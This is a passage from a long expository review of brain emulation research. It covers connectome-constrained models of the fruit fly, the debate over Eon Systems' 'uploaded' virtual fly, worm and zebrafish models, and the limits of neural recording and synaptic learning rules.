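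For a broader test, the team used optogenetics, which switches neurons on with light, to activate 106 cell types one at a time and see whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model had predicted extension for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It had predicted no effect for the other 95, but 4 of them produced some extension. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types. Because only 14 types had any effect, always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 92.

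Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91 percent agreed with experiments. Without the light-activation screen, where the answer was usually "no", the figure is 84 percent, which is a better guide to how well the model handles other questions.

The most persuasive results are those that direct connections alone would not have suggested. Two groups of touch neurons in the antennae connect to a cell that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed it. The model also predicted that a poorly understood class of taste neurons, previously linked to attraction to low salt, would suppress feeding. In living flies, these neurons stopped the response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, as predicted.

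The errors mostly follow from what the model leaves out. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent cell has no effect. This probably explains why the model missed a cell type called Phantom, which seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. It also missed the importance of another type, Usnea. When the researchers blocked a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, Usnea stopped contributing to feeding, which suggests that it signals partly through these slower chemicals. The model doesn't include neuropeptides, gap junctions or the shapes of neurons. Shiu and colleagues caution that even its firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and prefer to compare broad differences between conditions.

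### Training the missing numbers

One way to fill the gaps in a wiring map is to give every neuron the same constants. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead found the constants by training the network. They modelled the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. Many of these cells do not spike, so the model uses smoothly varying voltages.

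The wiring diagram set which neurons connected and the relative strength of connections between the same two cell types. Cells of the same type shared their constants, which left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million. The researchers fed the network film clips and adjusted these numbers until a second, small network could work out from its activity how the image was moving. The small network received only one instant of activity at a time, so the fly network had to compare earlier and later images.

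The team trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies, none of which they had used in training. Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and the ten models' typical prediction was right for all 32. The models also identified the cells known to detect the direction of motion.

Accurate predictions required both the real wiring and training on the task. Networks with the real wiring but random constants predicted responses to light and dark well, but responses to direction poorly. Trained networks did badly when they had only the average connections between cell types.

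The wiring and the task together still allowed more than one solution. In some of the 50 versions, a cell type called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it responded to downward motion or to no particular direction. The versions with the correct response had the lowest average error on the task, but it was less than half a percent lower than the error of the versions that responded to downward motion. A recording from T4c in a real fly would be enough to rule out the incorrect versions.

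### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly with a model brain. The fly walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae when virtual dust built up on it, then walked on and began to eat. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). The announcement, carried by the website Human Progress, attributed the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" and put the underlying brain model's accuracy at 95 percent.

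Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the technical account that followed within days, is much more modest. The company had joined existing parts. The brain was the model by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues. The body was NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints, built from an X-ray scan of a fly and run in ordinary physics software.

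The program runs in a loop. An event in the virtual world activates matching sensory neurons, and the brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into simple commands, such as a walking speed or a turn. Controllers in the body model carry out the commands for another 15 milliseconds of simulated movement, which changes what the fly senses next.

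| Behaviour | Input to the brain model | Neurons that the program reads | What engineers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and steering towards food | Taste signals | oDN1 for speed, DNa01 and DNa02 for turning | A controller trained to imitate real flies' walking |
| Grooming | Touch signals from virtual dust | Output neurons of the antennal grooming circuit | A controller for the leg movements |
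| Feeding | Sugar on the legs or proboscis | MN9 | The link from MN9's activity to the feeding movement |

The connectome therefore helped to select a behaviour, and the controllers produced the movements. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body, but the program used only a handful. Eon's engineers set the links between firing rates and movement by hand, and the company describes them as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen". The engineers also fed the output of Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model into the brain model, where it had little effect on the fly's behaviour. The virtual fly did not try to escape from threats, although stimulating the right neurons in the brain model without a body does activate escape neurons.

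One of the fullest replies is *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, in the newsletter *Preserving Hope*. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements. Eon's model has none of these neurons. The essay argues that a short script, with rules such as "if dust, groom", could replace the brain and produce much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* similarly argues that a body that already walks and grooms can turn almost any signal, even a random one, into something that looks like fly behaviour. The foundation, which works on how to validate brain emulations, wants developers to compare activity inside the model with activity in real flies. One candidate for this comparison is the fly's internal compass, a group of neurons whose activity tracks the direction the animal faces.

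Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem by connecting a model of the roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. They placed a small artificial network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The resulting "digital sphinx" walked like a fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual model, as suggesting that a random network connected to the body as Eon's was might also produce a walking fly.

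These criticisms are decisive for walking, because the fly's wiring contributed little to it, but weaker for feeding and grooming. In Shiu and colleagues' test, shuffled wiring almost never carried a sugar signal to MN9, so a virtual fly with a shuffled brain would probably fail to eat. Eon could run this control on the complete system and report which behaviours remain. A script would still pass this test, so passing would show only that the wiring matters to the demonstration, not that the model works like a fly's brain.

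Eon concedes much of this. Its technical account describes the fly as a research and demonstration platform and does not treat it as proof that structure alone can reproduce the animal's full behaviour. Shiu told The Transmitter that it is not a "full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. But Andregg defends the word "upload" by saying that uploading comes in levels. The essay in *Preserving Hope* replies that any model that uses anatomical wiring would then be a partial upload, including Shiu and colleagues' model before Eon gave it a body.

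Eon had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the combined system by mid-October 2026, according to *Муха на экране*, a review in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант. The review also notes that the 95 percent figure does not appear in Shiu and colleagues' paper. The figure may come from the light-activation screen, where 101 of 106 predictions (95 percent) were correct. Either way, it describes predictions about feeding and grooming circuits, not how much of a fly the model captures.

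It is unclear whether the model meets even the lower standard of a "minimal brain emulation." Shiu and colleagues modeled 127,400 neurons, about 91 percent of the 139,255 in the finished map, which meets the older 90 percent threshold but not the newer 95 percent one. Eon says the brain model has about 140,000 neurons, which would meet both. But the standard also requires diverse cell types, and the neurons in this model differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit.

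A model that included the nerve cord could do without some of the ready-made controllers, and the map of the fly's brain and cord that appeared in June 2026 makes such a model possible in principle. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a nervous system in which many local circuits coordinate behaviour, so a few commands from the brain may not be enough to describe how a fly moves.

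Another approach is to train the connectome itself. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fly's wiring as the layout of an artificial network and trains it by reinforcement learning to move a simulated body. This can show that the layout is useful for controlling a fly's legs, but not that the trained network uses it as a fly does, because training rewards good walking whether or not the network's internal activity resembles a fly's.

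### Why there is still no faithful worm

The roundworm has only 302 neurons, and its wiring map dates from 1986. OpenWorm, begun in the 2010s, combined the wiring with models of ion channels and of the worm's body. BAAIWorm, a more recent model by Chinese researchers, added a closed loop for crawling, in which the body's movement affects what the model senses. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, calls both remarkable given how little funding they had, but describes the models' behaviour as limited and often inaccurate.

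One reason is that the worm's activity is harder to predict from its wiring than the small size of its nervous system suggests. Few of its neurons spike, so a modeller cannot simply count spikes and apply a threshold. Many signals also travel outside the synapses. Shiu and colleagues cite experiments in which the anatomical connections alone did not predict well how activity moved through the worm's nervous system. They expect their own type of model to do poorly on any circuit with this much signalling outside synapses.

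The data are also incomplete. Schons estimates that the largest single-cell recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons. A modeller therefore has to choose many properties that can't be checked, and several different choices may produce similar crawling while being wrong about the cells.

The comparison with the fly can be misleading, though, because researchers have tested the fly model on an easier task. They check whether a taste or touch signal reaches a particular neuron, usually over a second of simulated time, while worm modellers try to reproduce a whole animal's movement as it interacts with its surroundings. No fly model has done this without ready-made controllers or training on the movement itself. The worm's poor record is evidence that a complete wiring map is not enough, and the fly results do not contradict that conclusion.

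### Zebrafish models

The zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can film activity in most of its brain at once. The largest recordings cover about 80 percent of its neurons, compared with about 1 percent in the adult fly.

Existing models only partly use this advantage. Schons describes simZFish, a 2024 model of how the larva moves in response to what it sees. It combines a simple network of neurons with a virtual visual system and a model of the body, and there is also a robot version that swims in water. The model represents one kind of behaviour and does not run a complete wiring map.

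ZAPBench, a test released in 2025, by contrast requires programs only to predict neural activity, without simulating a body or producing behaviour. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva during a series of tasks, and competing programs have to predict the next stretch of activity from the previous one. A program could do well without resembling a brain, and the first entrants were general forecasting methods, including one that treats the recording as a three-dimensional video.

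The test should become more useful for emulation once researchers finish reconstructing the wiring of the recorded brain. They can then build a model from that wiring and check its predictions cell by cell against recordings from the same fish. Fly modellers cannot do this, because they take the wiring from one animal and the recordings from others.

### Starting with mammals

The Blue Brain Project, the best-known attempt at a large brain model, skipped smaller animals. It set out in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain when, according to Schons, there was not even a computational model of a worm. The European Union's Human Brain Project later took on related goals, starting in 2013 with about €1 billion to spend over a decade.

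Blue Brain published detailed models of parts of the rat brain, including one with 4.2 million neurons. Schons says a rat has roughly three times as many neurons as a mouse, so this model has about 2 percent of the neurons in a rat's brain. The projects also produced useful tools and data, but they did not produce a complete model of a rodent brain, and Schons writes that several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

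The main obstacle was the lack of a wiring diagram to run. Anyone who models more than the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex mapped so far has to assume how most of the neurons connect. Modellers can infer typical connections from measurements of many animals, such as how often two types of cell connect. In 2020 a team did this for about 52,000 neurons of the mouse's visual cortex, then adjusted the connections until the model's firing resembled recordings from live mice. Such a model can help explain how a region of cortex behaves in general, but it cannot contain what a particular mouse has learned, because the modellers never measured that mouse's connections.

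Adding more neurons does not fix this. Researchers in China have run a model with as many neurons as a human brain, but it too used estimated wiring and was mainly a test of what a supercomputer could handle. As of October 2025, no one had used a rodent brain model to control the movements of a simulated body.

### Learning and individuality

None of these models learns as an animal does. In Shiu and colleagues' model, the strengths of the connections stay fixed during a run, however often the fly tastes sugar. Lappalainen and colleagues' network changed a great deal during training, but an engineering algorithm made those changes, and they stopped when training ended. Eon says its virtual fly largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. A real fly that has just eaten responds to sugar differently from a starved one.

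Hobbyists have tried to add learning. In September 2026, within days of the male fly map's release, the programmer Alex Wormuth connected a model based on it to the video game *Doom*. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes how damage in the game triggers a pulse in two dopamine neurons. The pulse changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre, according to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*. This resembles how real flies learn to avoid unpleasant things. But Wormuth warns that there is no evidence yet that the model learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning.

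None of these models represents an individual animal. The visual model repeats a wiring pattern assembled from partial reconstructions, and the rodent models use typical connections. Shiu and colleagues' model comes closest because its wiring comes from a single fly, but its other numbers are general values for the species, and its predictions were confirmed in different flies. No one tested what the mapped fly remembered or how it differed from other flies before its brain was imaged, so there is no way to check whether the model reproduces either. No team has yet taught an animal something, mapped its brain and found the learned response in a model built from the map.

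## What the wiring leaves undetermined, and why recordings are needed

A model built from a wiring diagram depends on numbers that the diagram does not contain, and these numbers can change what a circuit does. *Connectomes*, a review from September 2026, describes such a model as a twin of the wiring under assumed dynamics, not of the living brain. Researchers can estimate some of the missing numbers from dead tissue, but they have to measure others in living animals.

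### One diagram, many behaviours

Take two neurons, A and B, that inhibit each other. On its own, each would fire d times a second. Each spike per second from one neuron lowers the other's rate by w spikes per second, and no rate can fall below zero:

rate of A = d − w × (rate of B)

rate of B = d − w × (rate of A)

| d | w | Steady rates of A and B | Rates after A receives 2 spikes per second of extra drive |
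|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 6.7 and 6.7 | 8.8 and 6.3 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 6.7 and 6.7 | 12.2 and 2.2 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 12 and 0, or 0 and 12 | 14 and 0, or 0 and 12 |

The wiring diagram is the same in every row. With w at 1.5, the slightest difference between the neurons grows until one silences the other, so the pair can store which was more active. With w at 0.2 or 0.8, they settle at equal rates, and recording only those steady rates would not distinguish the two circuits. A small extra input to A would distinguish them, because B's rate would fall by 0.4 with w at 0.2 and by 4.4 with w at 0.8.

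Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012), in *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, studied a more realistic pair, a model of two mutually inhibiting neurons that help to time a leech's heartbeat. They varied eight parameters in every combination, changing the strengths of the synapses and of the currents through each cell's membrane. This produced 10.3 million versions of the pair, which fell into ten groups with different activity. In one group both neurons were silent, and in another they behaved differently from each other.

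Different parameter values can also produce the same behaviour. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that drives rhythmic movements of a crustacean's foregut. They found almost indistinguishable rhythms in versions with very different synapse strengths and cell properties. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of models of the same circuit that all share the same firing order and have similar timing. Across these models, seven of the 15 parameters each ranged over more than 94 percent of their allowed values.

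The general reason, given in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, is that a circuit has many more adjustable parameters than its output has independent features, so many settings must lead to the same output.

This could help emulation, because a modeller would need to find only one of the settings that work. But settings that match under one condition can differ under another, as the two-neuron example shows, and an emulated person would keep meeting new conditions. Some errors in the settings also matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes tests on 100 models of the crustacean circuit with different parameters but similar output. Changes to the synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changes to the cells' own membrane properties, which a wiring map does not show.

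These small circuits produce simple rhythms, but Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) argue in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that large models of spiking neurons also remain underconstrained, even with the best available data on connections. A large network might have fewer workable settings than a small circuit because it has to do more things.

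### Reading a synapse's strength from its size

Some of the missing numbers may be visible in the tissue. The fly brain model estimates a connection's strength by counting its synapses, but this may work poorly in mammals. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* cites recordings from pairs of neurons in rat cortex in which response strength varied 20-fold and was only weakly related to the number of synapses.

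A synapse's size is a better guide to its strength. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021) inserted glass electrodes into pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex. They made one neuron fire, measured the voltage change in the other, and filled both with dye. They then used an electron microscope to find every synapse between the two and measure its area. Synaptic strength rose in proportion to that area.

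*Structure and function of synapses in the first stages of processing* (Schuhknecht, 2019), a thesis by one of the researchers, describes the experiment in more detail. The team recorded from 59 connected pairs, but only ten met its standards for both the electrical and the anatomical data. In those ten, the correlation between size and strength was 0.73, so size accounted for about half of the variation in strength. These ten also had stronger connections, on average, than the other pairs the team analysed, so the result may be less reliable for weak connections.

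Average strength also does not fully describe a synapse. Neurons release transmitter in packets, and the average response to a spike is N × P × Q, where N is the number of sites that can release a packet, P is the chance that each site does so, and Q is the effect of one packet. Six sites with a 50 percent chance of release and an effect of 0.3 millivolts per packet give an average response of 0.9 millivolts, as do three sites with the same effect that always release. But the response of the first connection varies from spike to spike and could become stronger if P rose, while P in the second is already at its maximum.

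Holler and colleagues estimated that a synapse has at least 2.7 release sites on average, whereas neuroscientists had usually assumed one. Schuhknecht found no significant link between a synapse's size and its number of release sites, but ten pairs are too few to rule out a relationship.

All ten pairs were excitatory neurons in one layer of one brain region. The team also traced one connection from an excitatory neuron to an inhibitory one. It was much stronger than expected from its size, and it lost over 30 percent of its strength during the recording. Synapse size can therefore be used to estimate the average strength of some connections, but not how a synapse changes with use or how readily the receiving cell fires.

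### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

The most direct comparison of wiring with activity comes from the roundworm. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, engineered worms in which one colour of light activates neurons and another makes active neurons glow. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a pulse of light at a single neuron and filmed the other neurons in the head. They did this in 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each, and measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head.

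In 1,310 of these pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other, but a large share of directly connected pairs passed the opposite test, for having no response. Randi and colleagues also built a model from the wiring that included indirect routes through other neurons. It predicted response sizes less accurately than using the average response for every pair would have. When they adjusted the strength and sign of each connection to fit their measurements, the agreement improved but remained poor.

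Part of the explanation is that some signals do not travel through synapses. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms whose neurons could not properly release neuropeptides and some other chemicals outside synapses. The wiring predicted activity somewhat better in these worms. One neuron, called RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet in normal worms it strongly activated three types of neuron that the model had predicted would not respond. These responses were weak or absent in the mutants. Fifty-three pairs of neurons communicated in normal worms but not in mutants, some in less than a second.

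The measured map was also better than the wiring at predicting which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. Modellers can test their simulations against it. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) does this with a similar map, made by stimulating simulated neurons one at a time.

The experiment has limits. The worms were immobilised, and their added genes made them sluggish even when they were free to move. Repeating the same stimulation could change the size of the response and even its sign. Incorrect assumptions in the wiring-based model could explain some of its errors, though not the lack of response in directly connected pairs of neurons. Wiring may also predict activity better in mammals, because chemicals that drift between cells take much longer to cross a large brain than a worm's head.

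### How many neurons need recording

Researchers can find the numbers missing from a wiring diagram without measuring every pair of neurons by using knowledge of what the circuit does, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for the fly's visual system. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Ila Fiete argues that this is hard to do for a whole brain because nobody knows what most of its circuits do.

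Researchers can also record some neurons and use the wiring to infer what the rest are doing. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested this with pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, the "teacher" represented a brain. The "student" had the same wiring but lacked the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. They adjusted the properties of the student's neurons until the student matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest.

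The student predicted the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but failed without the wiring. The number of recorded neurons it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe what all the neurons are doing. In a fly's internal compass, for example, many cells fire, but their activity mainly represents one direction, so a few patterns describe most of it.

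If this holds for real brains, nobody would have to record all 86 billion neurons of a human brain, and researchers can use the theory to choose the most useful ones to record. But the teacher and student networks were all models with the same kind of equations, including the two teachers with wiring from flies, and each student had an exact copy of its teacher's wiring. A real connectome contains tracing errors and misses signals outside synapses, as the worm's does. The dimensionality of activity across the whole human brain is also unknown. It is probably much higher over a lifetime of varied activity than during one laboratory task, so the number of neurons that is enough for a fly's compass is little help in estimating how many would have to be recorded in a person.

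### Recording a living brain

Calcium imaging covers the most neurons. Researchers give an animal a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron, then film the brain through a microscope. The glow is an indirect, slow signal. Most systems take 1 to 30 images a second, so they miss individual spikes in many types of neuron.

Voltage imaging uses proteins whose brightness changes with the voltage across the cell membrane. It can show single spikes, but the signals are weaker and the microscope has to be much faster. Researchers have recently recorded tens of thousands of neurons this way in zebrafish larvae, though only for short periods.

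Electrodes measure the timing of spikes to within a millisecond. Modern probes such as Neuropixels, thin needles with many recording sites, pick up hundreds to a few thousand neurons, all close to the probe.

| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Speed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 150, or half of the total | 1.7 images per second | 16 minutes per worm |
| Fruit fly | About 1 percent by one estimate, tens of thousands by another | Usually 1 to 30 images per second | Minutes to hours |
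| Zebrafish larva | About 80 percent at most | About 1 image per second in a recording of 71,721 neurons | 2 hours in the same recording |
| Mouse, imaging | About 1 million, or just over 1 percent | Usually 1 to 30 images per second | Minutes to hours |
| Mouse, electrodes | Up to several thousand | Every spike | Minutes to hours |
| Human, electrodes | Few, in a very small volume | Every spike | Limited by the patient's treatment |

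According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once as of September 2025, even at the slower speed of calcium imaging. Randi and colleagues recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in the worm's head, but only by combining recordings from many worms. A recording of 71,721 neurons in a larval zebrafish covers 72 percent of the brain if it has 100,000 neurons, but only 51 percent if it has 140,000.

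The recordings are also brief. A roundworm lives for about two weeks, so a 16-minute recording covers less than a thousandth of its life. Most large recordings also require the animal's head to stay still, which limits the behavior researchers can observe.

### Why a human brain is out of reach

Brain tissue scatters light, so two-photon microscopes, the usual tool for imaging below the surface, can image only about a millimetre deep. The human cortex is two to four millimetres thick, and much of the brain lies several centimetres down. Imaging also requires a foreign gene in nearly every neuron.

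Electrodes can reach deeper, but each recording site can distinguish individual neurons only within about a tenth of a millimetre. Even if the spheres around these sites could fill the brain without overlapping, covering its 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take nearly 290 million sites. The probes would also displace tissue and damage blood vessels.

Heat is another limit. Even at a billionth of a watt per neuron, implants recording all 86 billion neurons would release 86 watts inside the skull, more than four times what the brain uses. At 200 samples a second per neuron, they would produce 17 trillion samples a second. Existing data centres could handle that much data, but the implants would have to send it out of the head without overheating the brain.

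Zanichelli and colleagues describe recording from 100 million neurons as a key goal for the coming decade, and warn that physical limits may eventually stop further growth. That number is more than all the neurons in a mouse brain, but only about 0.1 percent of those in a human brain. Scanning does not face these limits, because researchers can cut up fixed tissue and image it for as long as they like. A complete wiring diagram of a human brain is therefore more realistic than a complete recording of its activity.

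### Measuring how well models predict activity

Researchers also need recordings to test whether a model is any good. In *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the zebrafish prediction test and how well the first programs did. They held a six-day-old larva by the head and showed it scenes that included moving patterns and flashes. Signals from its tail controlled how the patterns moved, so to the fish it looked as if it was swimming.

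A program receives about four seconds or four minutes of activity and has to predict the next half minute. Its score is the average difference between the predicted and recorded activity of each neuron. Lueckmann and colleagues compared the programs with two simple methods, one that repeats each neuron's recent average and one that repeats its usual response to whatever the fish is seeing.

Most programs beat both on average, though not always by much. Given only four seconds of activity, just 53 of 120 runs predicted activity half a minute ahead more accurately than the usual response did. Programs that combined information from different neurons did not clearly outperform those that predicted each neuron from its own past, except for a video-based model that did best with the short input. Errors were often larger in the pallium, a region that probably contributes to learning and memory.

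A perfect score is impossible because some brain activity is random, and nobody knows how close to perfect a model could get. The test also can't show whether a model gets the timing of spikes right, because each image takes almost a second to record. Once the same fish's wiring diagram is finished, any improvement from adding it to the models will show how much the wiring contributes beyond past activity.

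### Learning the rules in small animals

Since a complete recording of a human brain is out of reach, Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure determines activity in animals where researchers can measure both. The goal is to find a rule h such that θ = h(s), where s is what a scan shows about a neuron or synapse, such as its shape, size and proteins, and θ is the set of numbers a model needs. Researchers would then apply h to a scan of a much larger brain. The link between synapse size and strength is one small part of such a rule.

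To find what the wiring leaves undetermined, a team would record and stimulate as many neurons as possible in a worm, fly or zebrafish larva, then map the wiring and key molecules of the same animal. Stimulation is necessary because two neurons can fire together without affecting each other, for example when a third drives both. From these data, the team would work out a rule for predicting activity from wiring and molecules. It would then test the rule by scanning another animal, predicting its activity, and comparing the prediction with a recording it had set aside.

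Davy Deng, a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT, wants to start with the worm, combining its wiring with the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal during behaviour. Schons thinks the first emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years.

The strongest objection is that a rule learned in small animals may not hold in people. The clearest case is the worm, which has few spiking neurons. Rodents are also an imperfect guide, because human synapses tend to contain more packets of transmitter and have larger contact areas than rodent synapses do. Synapses also differ between regions of the cortex in how reliably they release transmitter and how they change with use. If the rule were slightly wrong for one type of human neuron, the emulation would repeat the error in every neuron of that type, and there would be no whole-brain recording to reveal it.

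Researchers can test part of this objection before anyone builds a human emulation. The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex comes from an animal whose neural activity researchers had also recorded. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) uses the position, wiring and activity of nearly 12,000 of its excitatory neurons to guide the training of artificial networks. The same data could show whether a rule learned in fish or flies works in a mammal. Scientists could also repeat Holler and colleagues' experiment on living human tissue removed during surgery. They could use such samples to correct the rule for individual synapses and cell types, but the samples are too small to show whether it predicts the activity of circuits that span the whole brain.

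## Learning, chemistry and the body: what a model of a human mind must include

Even if researchers could turn a scan into a complete set of starting values for a model, they would still need rules for how those values change as the person learns, sleeps or grows tired. These changes take milliseconds to weeks, and neuroscientists understand the fast ones much better than the slow ones.

### Four timescales

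| Process | What changes | What drives it | Quality of models | What a person without it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling (milliseconds) | Voltages and currents | Incoming spikes | Good for single neurons | Perceive, think or move |
| Short-term plasticity (up to seconds) | How much transmitter a synapse releases | The synapse's own recent activity | Good | Probably adjust normally to constant sounds and sensations |
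| Long-term plasticity (minutes to hours) | The strength of a synapse | Activity in both neurons, and neuromodulators | Good for particular laboratory tests, uncertain in a living brain | Remember a conversation the next day |
| Structural plasticity (days to weeks) | Which synapses exist | Learning and sensory experience | Poor | Probably build up skills over months |

Models of signalling, such as the integrate-and-fire equation, rest on physics that experiments have supported for decades. Short-term plasticity also has simple models that fit the data well, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In one of them, the Tsodyks–Markram model, each spike uses up part of a synapse's supply of transmitter, which refills over time. If each spike uses half of what is left, and the spikes come too quickly for any refilling, the first three spikes produce responses of 50, 25 and 12.5 percent of the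 maximum.

Long-term plasticity usually starts with calcium flowing into the receiving neuron. A large inflow activates enzymes that strengthen the synapse, partly by adding receptors, and a smaller one activates enzymes that weaken it. *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (Inglebert and Debanne, 2021) describes exceptions, including cortical cells in which the same rise in calcium can lead to either result.

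Synapses also appear and disappear over days and weeks. *Advances in two-photon imaging for monitoring neural activity in behaving mice* (2025) cites research in which a third of the new dendritic spines that formed early in learning appeared in clusters. Neuroscientists know less about where new synapses form and which survive than about any of the faster changes.

A model with only signalling and short-term plasticity might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It would somewhat resemble Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of events after surgeons removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain in 1953. But Molaison could still learn new motor skills with practice, which the model could not do because its synapses would never change for long.

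### A learning rule, worked through

The best-known rule for long-term plasticity is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. In its usual form, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. Sjöström and Gerstner (2010), in *Spike-timing dependent plasticity*, give a common version:

Δw = A₊ × e^(−x/τ₊) if x > 0

Δw = −A₋ × e^(x/τ₋) if x < 0

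Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, and x is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike. A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible changes. The constants τ₊ and τ₋, both around 10 milliseconds, set how quickly the effect fades as the time between the two spikes grows.

Suppose a synapse starts with a strength of 1 and that A₊ and A₋ are both 0.01. If the sending neuron fires 5 milliseconds before the receiving one, the synapse gains 0.01 × e^(−0.5) = 0.00607. Experimenters typically repeat such a pairing 50 to 100 times. After 60 pairings, one second apart, the strength is 1 + 60 × 0.00607 = 1.36.

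| Which neuron fires first | Gap | Change per pairing | Strength after 60 pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | 5 ms | +0.00607 | 1.36 |
| Sending | 20 ms | +0.00135 | 1.08 |
| Receiving | 5 ms | −0.00607 | 0.64 |
| Receiving | 20 ms | −0.00135 | 0.92 |

The formula fails when pairings follow each other quickly. If the receiving neuron always fires 10 milliseconds after the sending one, and the pairings repeat 50 times a second, each receiving spike also comes 10 milliseconds before the next sending spike. With the values above, strengthening and weakening almost cancel out, but in real synapses faster pairing produces more strengthening. Modellers can correct the formula by making strengthening depend on three spikes, one from the sending neuron and two from the receiving one.

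### From the dish to the living brain

Most measurements of STDP come from brain slices or cultured neurons in fluid that contains too much calcium. Inglebert and Debanne put the natural concentration in young rodents at 1.3 to 1.8 millimolar, but most experiments have used 2 to 3. In tests they describe on one type of hippocampal synapse, the synapses followed the classic rule at 3 millimolar, weakened whichever neuron fired first at 1.8, and did not change at 1.3.

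The classic rule returned at natural calcium levels when the researchers raised the pairing rate from 0.3 to between 5 and 10 per second, or made the receiving neuron fire three or four times in each pairing. *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* (2022) reports a similar pattern in simulated neocortex. At 1.2 millimolar calcium, the changes were smaller, and strengthening required stimulation at least 30 times a second.

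Other laboratory choices can reverse the rule. Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026), in *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window*, studied rat synapses that run from the cortex to the striatum, a region involved in movement and habits. These synapses grow stronger when the receiving neuron fires first, the opposite of the usual pattern. In other experiments on the same pathway, researchers blocked GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and found the usual pattern.

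Neurons in a living brain also fire irregularly, but most experimenters space their pairings evenly. Dembitskaya and colleagues compared the two with 100 pairings at an average of one a second. When the receiving neuron fired about 50 milliseconds first, regular pairings had no effect, but irregular ones strengthened the synapse by 27 percent. When the sending neuron fired first, regular pairings weakened the synapse by 26 percent and irregular ones did not change it significantly, although the gaps differed (23 milliseconds for regular pairings and 32 for irregular ones).

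The researchers had predicted both results with a calcium-based model fitted only to regular pairings. This is encouraging because it suggests that a rule closer to the underlying chemistry can carry over to new firing patterns, although they tested it in slices.

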